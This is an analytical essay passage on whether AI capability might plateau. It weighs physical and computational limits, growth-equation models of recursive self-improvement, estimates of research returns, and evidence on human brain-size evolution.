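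AIXI sets a provable ceiling on one carefully defined measure of intelligence. But K can't be computed either, so nobody can work out how far below AIXI a human scores. Standard AIXI also cannot treat its own program as part of the world it acts in, so it is a poor model of a machine that rewrites itself. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, mention a 2025 extension that deals with this. They also think that training a large model to predict text may be a limited approximation of AIXI, but they describe the arguments for this as incomplete.

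### Problems that stay hard for any mind

The proof that AIXI can't be computed goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker answers "stops" and stopping if it answers "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave, so it can't exist.

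In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out that no growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy agrees in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), but replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This reply seems right, since Turing's theorem applies to humans with computers as much as to an AI, and so gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

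Some problems are solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. A problem belongs to the class P if some program solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. Solutions to such problems would be easy to check but, in the worst case, hard to find.

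Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices and can be solved only by trying every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. A problem with 400 such choices has more combinations than that.

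Some critics conclude from computational complexity theory that AI can't become much more capable than people. The writer Gwern Branwen calls this highly unlikely in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, because the argument needs many doubtful premises. One is that only a perfect answer to the hardest case will do. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that the theorems mostly concern deterministic programs that have to solve every case, as problems grow without limit. Finding the shortest route through a set of places, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case. Even so, a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006, and delivery companies do well with routes that are only nearly the shortest.

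Branwen also argues that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionately large benefits. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round will win a contest of 101 independent rounds about 84% of the time, and one of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. So even if hard problems keep an AI's advantage over people small, it could still win almost every long competition.

Computational hardness does impose practical limits in some cases. lazygraduatestudent, a commenter on Branwen's essay who studies complexity theory, accepts the usual objections but says that many problems really are difficult, for reasons the theory explains. Encryption is a good example because people design it to be hard to break in typical cases, not just in the worst case. Even a very intelligent intruder would do better to steal a 256-bit key than to search for it by trial, which takes up to about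 10^77 attempts. If each attempt used only the energy needed to erase one bit, trying every key with a gigawatt of power would still take more than 10^47 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

The commenter's example is chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements that are 1,000 times more precise will extend the forecast by only 20 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere because errors in its smallest eddies grow much faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. More intelligence would help little with forecasting beyond that limit, but it might help a good deal with building flood defences, which don't depend on knowing when a storm will come.

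Yampolskiy underestimates these limits when he suggests that quantum computers or some form of "hypercomputation" would avoid most of them. Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster, but few researchers expect them to solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently, and nobody has shown that hypercomputers are possible.

Genewein and colleagues conclude more cautiously that to show an important task lies beyond a superintelligence, someone would have to prove that good approximate solutions are out of reach, not just exact ones. Such proofs are much rarer than proofs about exact solutions. In chess, for example, no machine will play provably perfectly, because there are too many possible games to search, but machines already play far better than any person. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can get may be to look for one and run it.

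### Whether people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues that human understanding is already as broad as understanding can be. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". He compares them with universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A cheap home computer from the 1980s is as universal in this sense as the newest supercomputer.

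Deutsch thinks people have the same property when it comes to explanations. If an AI understood something we could not, he argues, it could only be because our brains were too slow or had too little memory, and we can make up for both with notebooks, computers and patience. On this view, later minds may be faster and remember more, but they can't have a kind of understanding that is closed to people. Yampolskiy describes a related idea based on the Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can, and he says some experts regard human intelligence as special for this reason.

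The weak point is the step from running a program to understanding it. A person working through an H100's calculations by hand, at one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. They would have followed every rule correctly and might understand none of it. Deutsch can reply that people understand an explanation by breaking it into parts and learning each one, not by simulating the thing it explains. That works for general relativity, but it is an open question whether every explanation breaks into parts small enough for a person to hold in mind and connect within a lifetime. Computational universality doesn't settle that question.

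Even if Deutsch is right, greater speed and memory allow large improvements. An old home computer and a supercomputer are equally universal, but computing did not plateau in the 1980s.

Better methods can matter as much as faster hardware. To sort a billion names, a simple program that compares every name with every other makes about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. A well-designed one makes about 3 × 10^10. At a billion comparisons a second, the first takes 16 years and the second 30 seconds. Both produce the same list, so in Deutsch's sense neither can do anything the other can't. People can learn the better method because it fits in a few lines. A skill that consists of billions of numbers inside a trained neural network is much harder to pass on to a person.

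Walsh objects to relying on speed, arguing that a dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answers, not very persuasively, that a dog might learn to play if someone trained it for thousands of years. Deutsch's argument provides a better answer. If people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, a person who thinks faster can eventually understand anything, and a human-level AI would gain from speed in a way that the dog would not. So anyone who accepts that people are universal explainers has a strong reason to expect fast machines of human quality to achieve far more than people do.

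Training a surgeon or a physicist takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy a trained AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Copies of the same system can also share what they learn directly, without putting it into words. Genewein and colleagues think AI will probably not level off around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together as well as what a single system can do.

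Each system in a collective might stay at the human level while the collective became far more capable, much as a research institute can do work that none of its members could do alone. Some problems can be divided among many workers, but others depend on a single insight that a million copies of the same mind might all miss.

Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an "abstraction barrier" might stall individual AI systems near the human level. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that systems which learn mainly from human writing may be unable to form basic new concepts. The group asks readers to imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

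This worry is reasonable, but it applies to one way of training rather than to minds in general. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. But games, unlike nature, have fixed rules and give an immediate result. An AI developing new concepts in biology or physics would have to test them by experiment, so the barrier might only slow its progress to the pace of laboratory work.

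### Which near plateaus these limits support

Machines are close to the ceiling on some tasks and have already reached it on others. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so no player, however intelligent, can beat a perfect opponent. Scores on a test made up of such tasks must eventually level off.

The physical limit most likely to slow progress soon is the time that experiments and construction take, which no neat formula describes. Genewein and colleagues note that the world runs in real time and that simulations can't replace every experiment. If a researcher needs to know how a drug affects patients over five years, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait five years, unless it finds a quicker measurement that predicts the result. The same applies to building chip factories and power stations.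 These delays lengthen the time between improvements but don't limit how far improvement can go.

None of these limits gives a reason to expect general ability to stop at about the human level. The limits set by Landauer's principle, the Margolus–Levitin theorem and the Bekenstein bound all lie far above what the brain achieves, and the mathematical limits apply equally to people and machines. The case for a plateau near the human level has to rest on other grounds, such as rising difficulty, scarce inputs or a flaw in present methods. The physical limits do mean that no real process of improvement can go on for ever, but Ord points out that growth may pass through many powers of ten before it levels off. How quickly it grows depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

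## When a self-improvement loop speeds up, slows or stops

If each gain is half the one before, the total approaches a ceiling, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh uses a halving series to argue that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and never double its intelligence. Yampolskiy replies with the second series.

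The two kinds of series can look very similar for a long time. If round n adds 1/n^1.1 instead of 1/n, the total never passes about 10.6. After 1,000 rounds, the 1/n total is roughly 7.5 and the other is 5.6, and both are still rising slowly. Someone with slightly inaccurate records of those rounds would struggle to tell which series had the ceiling.

Yampolskiy adds that a system might get better at finding improvements, in which case its gains need not shrink. A series cannot show whether the gains will shrink, because it takes the size of each one as given. A growth equation instead makes the gains depend on the system's current ability.

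### The growth equation

The usual equation for a self-improvement loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, measures how strongly present ability affects further progress. If r is 0, ability has no effect on progress and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which produces exponential growth. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but more slowly than any exponential. If r is above 1, A goes to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

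Ord derives r from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%, because some of them duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.8 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 43% each time technology doubles. Jones thought growth had stayed steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had kept growing.

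Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the total labour is L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. An AI that becomes twice as efficient is like a research staff that doubles in size. The loop accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra staff speed up research more than the rising difficulty slows it.

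Two cases show how much depends on this comparison. Both start from A = 1, with k set so that ability initially grows at a rate of 100% a year. In the slowing loop, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r = 0.8 and A = (1 + kt/5)^5. In the accelerating loop, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so r = 1.2 and A = 1/(1 − kt/5)^5.

| Ability | Slowing loop: years taken | Growth rate then | Accelerating loop: years taken | Growth rate then |
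|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% a year | 0 | 100% a year |
| 32 | 5 | 50% a year | 2.5 | 200% a year |
| 3,125 | 20 | 20% a year | 4 | 500% a year |
| 100,000 | 45 | 10% a year | 4.5 | 1,000% a year |
| Infinity | never | – | 5 | – |

In the accelerating loop, ability becomes infinite at t = 5/k, which here is five years. In the slowing loop, ability eventually grows like the fifth power of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling but ability never stops rising. That rate takes 495 years to fall to 1% a year, and by then ability has risen ten billionfold. Whether that counts as a plateau depends on the period being considered.

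Researchers usually try to estimate the returns ratio, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio is 0.75 in the slowing loop and about 1.33 in the accelerating one. The ratio and the growth exponent both pass 1 exactly when λ passes β.

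The ratio doesn't determine how quickly anything happens, though. If λ were 0.08 and β were 0.06, the ratio would still be 1.33, but r would be only 1.02 and the loop would take ten times as long to reach infinity.

Ord also points out that this derivation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not strictly of intelligence. A company that could run a billion human-level researchers would have a huge amount of labour, even if none of them were cleverer than a person. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since it leaves out any gains from AI systems making themselves more intelligent.

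### What gives a loop a ceiling

No value of r produces a ceiling. Even if r is −1, so that each doubling of ability halves the speed of progress, A still grows like the square root of time. Ord calls the lack of a ceiling a by-product of the equation's simple form. Anyone who fits this equation to data has therefore ruled out a ceiling before looking at the data.

The logistic equation does have one:

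dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on A. While A is small, the last term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and the ceiling is one million. After ability has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has fallen by only 0.1%. When ability reaches 100,000, the growth rate is still 90% of the original. Ability then climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about the time it took to double six times at the start. So a plateau can come quite soon after a long period of steady exponential growth.

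Ord applies a similar damping term to faster-than-exponential growth, and that growth levels off too. The damping might come from approaching the best possible design, or from the system's growing size and complexity, which could halt progress while much better designs were still possible. Walsh cites a related idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that science faces a "complexity brake" because understanding natural systems more deeply takes ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen's argument is a reason to expect β to be large, but it would take a further argument to show that complexity imposes a ceiling.

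### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI has to design a successor, which can't contribute until it finishes training. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time, and its length makes a surprisingly large difference.

If r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. Suppose instead that the system improves in rounds, each of which takes one unit of time and adds A² to its ability. Its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. At t = 1 it has only reached 2. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

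Ord proves that a singularity, in which ability reaches infinity by a fixed date, occurs only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/2^n of a year, infinitely many generations fit into one year. Gains of 1/n, as in Yampolskiy's series, are then enough to produce a singularity, even though each is smaller than the last.

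Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a loop in 1985. If AI systems did the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of those systems and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

If we also assume that no doubling can take less than a week, the singularity disappears, but growth doesn't level off. After about four years, computers would be doubling in speed every week. Those 52 doublings a year would multiply their speed by 4.5 × 10^15, unless something else got in the way.

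Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some loops, such as inventing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, take decades. Improving pretraining, the long main stage in which a language model learns from text, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold may take seconds, but it affects only a small part of the system.

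He considers it plausible that each round would raise ability by a fixed percentage. In that case an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and ability grows exponentially at a much faster pace.
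4. Ability nears a ceiling and levels off.

For example, if each round adds 20% and takes six months, ability grows 44% a year. If each round takes one week, ability grows about 13,000-fold in a year. In the third phase the growth rate has stopped rising, so an observer expecting a singularity might think the explosion was over, even though ability would be increasing faster than ever. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

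### Why early returns cannot settle the outcome

Suppose ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, ability would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. That is faster than any exponential, but ability would never become infinite. Someone using the simple growth equation would wrongly expect a singularity, because in that equation a rising growth rate means that r is above 1.

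Whether a loop reaches infinity depends on its returns at every level of ability, including levels that nobody has seen. A loop with weak returns now could still get there if they strengthen enough later, and one with strong returns could still hit a ceiling. Ord therefore treats measured returns as evidence, but not very strong evidence. If they are near the border between slowing and accelerating, ordinary measurement error could reverse the conclusion. He also recommends looking at how the returns have been changing, and how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

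Human population is a good test of such extrapolation. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model that extrapolated this kind of growth to an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off at about 10 or 11 billion.

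By Kremer's figures, world population rose from roughly 125,000 to three billion, more than 20,000-fold, before the pattern broke down in the 1960s. So an equation can fail as a long-range forecast and still describe growth on that scale.

The pattern broke because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, so new technology no longer produced a faster-growing population. In the AI version, L = CA, better software immediately provides more labour on the same computers. A fall in the birth rate has no obvious equivalent there, but something else could limit the loop, such as the supply of computing power for experiments.

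### Chalmers's argument and its obstacles

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion without measuring any returns. He uses "AI" for a system about as intelligent as a person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step, decades for the second and years for the third.

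The step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates intelligent beings, but parents can't easily adjust the process to create much more intelligent ones. Machine learning is a better candidate, because its developers can change the algorithm or train the system for longer.

Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, under which the gains don't shrink, for the step from AI+ to AI++. If each round raised ability by 10%, ability would rise more than a thousandfold in 73 rounds. If every round takes the same time, this is exponential growth, with r = 1. His argument requires only enough rounds before the gains fade, not a singularity or a rising growth rate.

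Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles include a limit on intelligence not far above the human level, failure to build a good enough first system, and diminishing returns. He doubted that diminishing returns would stop the process, because he expected a 10% gain in ability to produce breakthroughs that made the next gain bigger than 10%. That expectation is little more than a guess, and one way to test it is to estimate the returns ratio. Correlation obstacles arise if improving one capacity does not also improve other important ones.

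His remaining group, manifestation obstacles, covers cases in which an explosion is possible but doesn't happen. A war might interrupt it, resources might run out, or people or machines might decide against it. Lem's Golem, which could go further but chooses to wait, would be an example. Chalmers thought motivation was the most serious obstacle of all. Growth equations like those above can't rule it out, because they apply only if the researchers keep working.

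Walsh thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion confuses the intelligence needed for a task with the capacity to improve that intelligence. He points out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning, and people still had to do that work. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest objection to an explosion, but notes that a machine better than people at everything would, by definition, be better at AI research.

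The evidence favoured Walsh in 2016, but it has changed since. Ord lists AI systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly, and that have helped write the code for new AI systems. These examples show that AI's abilities can help improve AI, but not that the effect is strong enough for the improvement to sustain itself.

Walsh also doubts that human-level intelligence is a special tipping point. That may well be true of intelligence in general, but the human level matters in the growth model because people currently do the research. Better software increases only part of the research labour while some tasks still require people, but increases all of it once AI can do every task.

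### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that supporters of such an explosion assume too much growth for too long. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take 20 years, so many supporters assume faster growth. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

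Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources are limited, and intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He argues that these reasons put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, but he doesn't say they make one impossible.

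That seems fair for an explosion as large as the one he describes. But in a footnote he separates it from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. His argument has less force against an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, with years of progress in a few months, which might end long before machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people.

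Thorstad's objection about ideas also leaves open whether λ is greater than β, which is all an explosion requires. His evidence from drugs, farming and computer chips shows that research productivity falls, which means that β is greater than zero. Both loops in the table above already assume this.

Computer chips illustrate the difference. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) nevertheless puts the historical returns ratio for computing hardware at about 7, meaning that the cost of computing power halved about seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. Forethought warns that this may be an overestimate, but the true ratio would be below 1 only if the error were very large.

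Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion about the whole economy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth*. They found that growth could be faster than exponential even with strongly diminishing returns, if the returns to producing ideas fell slowly enough. The Foundation objects that this result needs some "mammoth assumptions", including that inputs to production can keep accumulating, which shifts the disagreement from ideas to machines, energy and materials.

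Thorstad also criticises how Bostrom derives such rapid growth. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort put into it by what he calls recalcitrance, the system's resistance to being improved. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, the speed of improvement is proportional to intelligence squared, so r = 2.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Bostrom supports his claim that recalcitrance falls by citing past progress in hardware and software, which suggests that intelligence has doubled every 18 months. Thorstad replies that hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising. This reply has the same weakness as his comparison of intelligence with hardware, since both depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

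### Estimating the returns to AI research

Forethought partly avoids the problem of scale by measuring software efficiency. It asks what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the amount of hardware then stayed fixed.

Forethought begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows, which Forethought calls a fizzle, and the returns ratio is about 0.63. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, each needs only three-quarters of the time of the one before, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The returns ratio is then about 1.71. At the border between slowing down and speeding up, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as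 the last.

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, a ratio of 0.7 would make each later doubling take 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, perhaps as quickly as the best AI systems now improve from all causes, so even a loop that was slowing down could be very fast at first. With a ratio of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

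Forethought estimates the real ratio mainly from work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of the returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (logic puzzles with true-or-false variables) | 3.5 |
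| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |

Forethought puts more weight on image recognition than on the other fields. The figure for algorithms in general is especially weak. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, which may be a poor guide to how much research went into those algorithms. The image recognition data measure how efficiently developers could train a system, but the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can support depends on how efficiently trained systems run.

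These figures leave out improvements made after training and methods that make a model run faster, which Forethought thinks could raise the ratio by up to two times. New capabilities might double it again, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. However, computing power grew rapidly during the years covered by the data, and that growth may have caused much of the software improvement. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between about 0.5 and 2 for a case where hardware is fixed. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and it depends a good deal on judgement.

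Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But each increase in computing power may also have made new, easy discoveries possible, and that would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

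*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the exact conditions for software alone to produce an explosion. If research labour cannot easily replace computing power, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. In an intermediate case, where labour can partly replace computing power, the accelerating loop in the table above would keep accelerating only if labour had more than 75% of the weight in research and computing power had the rest.

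The other obstacle Forethought examines in detail is training time, because the largest models take months to train. It suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model. If each run were somewhat shorter than the last, progress could keep accelerating. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. Both can be right in practice, since a minimum of a few days would prevent a singularity but still allow a very rapid explosion.

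Forethought concludes that an explosion is fairly likely under these conditions, though it isn't confident. It accepts that the ratio cannot stay above 1 for ever, because at a fundamental limit further research would bring no improvement and the ratio would be zero. An explosion would begin to slow some time before it reached the limit, when the ratio fell below 1. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to be only slightly above the first systems that can replace human researchers. It argues that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science and engineering, not the most intelligent possible.

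## Where human and animal cognition has levelled off

If Forethought is right that minds much cleverer than ours are possible, something other than a limit on intelligence must explain why human minds have not kept improving. There are cases in evolution, schooling, ageing and careers where a measure of ability, or of what ability earns, has stopped rising. Whether machines might stop improving for the same reasons depends on what caused each case.

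### Brain size over millions of years

Researchers can't measure intelligence directly from fossils, so they measure the space inside the skull. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 of these measurements from apes and human ancestors of the last ten million years and looked for when the trend changed.

The brains of *Australopithecus*, a group of small upright apes that includes our probable ancestors, stayed at about 450 cubic centimetres from 3.5 to 2 million years ago, even as new species appeared. Before 2.1 million years ago, brain size grew by only about 7% per million years. Around the time *Homo erectus* appeared, it began to grow fast enough to more than double in a million years. From about 1.5 million years ago, it grew by roughly 55% per million years.

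An observer just before brain size began to increase would have had more than a million years of nearly flat records, and could reasonably have reported a plateau. Human brains are now about three times as large, so that plateau was not an upper limit.

Even at its fastest, brain size grew by only about 0.002% per generation, too little for anyone living through it to notice. Over 5,000 years, roughly the length of recorded history, that adds up to 0.4%. Recorded history is therefore too short to show whether brain size has reached a plateau on an evolutionary timescale.

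Bigger brains were not inevitable either. *Homo naledi*, which lived at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, had one of about 430, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* reports that brains also appear to have shrunk in some lineages of birds, bats, elephants, hippopotamuses, and cattle and their relatives. Large animals often evolve smaller bodies on islands, which explains some of these cases but not all.

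### The dispute over a recent decrease

DeSilva and colleagues found another change about 3,000 years ago, when human brains began to shrink some 50 times faster than they had ever grown. At the estimated rate, they would have shrunk by about 11% since then. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on writing, other people's knowledge and group decisions, so a large brain was no longer worth the energy it used. They compare this to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could. But the evidence from ants is mixed. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that in some groups of ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains.

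Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, argued that the data could not support the claim that human brains shrank 3,000 years ago. More than half of the skulls (578) fell into the most recent 100-year category, while only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. They then averaged the skulls of our own species by century, so that a century with hundreds of skulls counted no more than a century with one. They found no change 3,000 years ago and no trend over the past 300,000 years.

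In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva and colleagues conceded that their sample was heavily skewed towards modern skulls. They dropped a disputed 19th-century collection and added skulls from the underrepresented period, but objected that averaging by century gives one odd skull the same weight as hundreds of typical ones. In the revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, against about 1,304 for recent people. They also cited nearly 90 years of earlier work, including a study of 14,000 skulls that found a decrease of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres. Body size fell too, but by one estimate that would explain only about 22 cubic centimetres of the decrease.

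The decrease in brain size seems fairly likely, since researchers have found it with different skulls and methods. Its date is much less certain, and the explanation based on shared knowledge depends on that date. The two sides agree on the longer plateau, as neither finds any consistent change in our species' brain size from 300,000 years ago until the end of the last Ice Age.

Brain size is also a rough guide to ability. In scans of living people, its correlation with IQ is only about 0.2 to 0.3. Neanderthal brains were as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them. If human brains did shrink by about 10% in the last 10,000 years, they shrank while people were inventing farming, cities and engines. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* uses this point to argue against judging cognitive ability by brain size.

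### What ancient DNA adds

A brain could change how it works without changing size. Geneticists look for such changes with polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants of many genes, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with some trait in people alive today.

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether genetic variants had risen or fallen in frequency more than migration and chance would explain. The genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and after that the trend was close to zero.

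The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is measured against the spread of the genetic score, which predicts only a small part of the differences between people. If the score accounted for 10% of those differences, the rise would correspond to about 3.5 IQ points from the variants it covers, rather than the 11 points that 0.74 standard deviations would mean on an IQ test.

Even that may overstate what anyone knows. Akbari and colleagues point out that nobody could have taken an intelligence test in a society without writing, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants that raise the test score overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and diet could have driven the selection. They found no selection on brain volume. They repeated their analysis of a related trait, years of schooling, using genetic effects measured in East Asians and within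 families. The signal remained, though it was much weaker in the family data.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. But a separate score, based on parts of the genome that affect language and changed unusually fast in our ancestors, stayed flat for almost 20,000 years. These results may not hold everywhere, because most such research has covered only Europe, as Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) note in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*. The genetic evidence is a reason not to treat the plateau in brain size as a plateau in cognition, but it cannot yet show which mental abilities changed or by how much.

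### Why bigger brains may not be worth having

Evolution favours a bigger brain only while it leads to more surviving descendants. Suppose a mutation makes people cleverer and so raises the number of their surviving children by 1%, but the extra food it requires lowers that number by 2%. The mutation will tend to die out. Brain size tends to settle where the gain in surviving descendants from a little more tissue equals the loss, which could be well below the largest size biology allows.

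The most obvious drawback of a larger brain is the energy it uses. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in young children the share is well over half. According to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, diet seems to be the main predictor of brain size across primates, and cooking may have fuelled the growth of human brains by releasing more energy from food. A brain 10% larger would need about two more watts, or 41 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana provides. That hardly matters when food is plentiful, but it might have mattered a good deal to early humans during a bad winter.

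Birth also constrains brain size. A newborn's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, although its brain is less than a third of its adult size. Some anthropologists think the mother's metabolism sets the limit instead, because by nine months the fetus needs about as much energy as she can supply. Either way, a larger adult brain would have to do more of its growing after birth, which would mean a longer helpless childhood.

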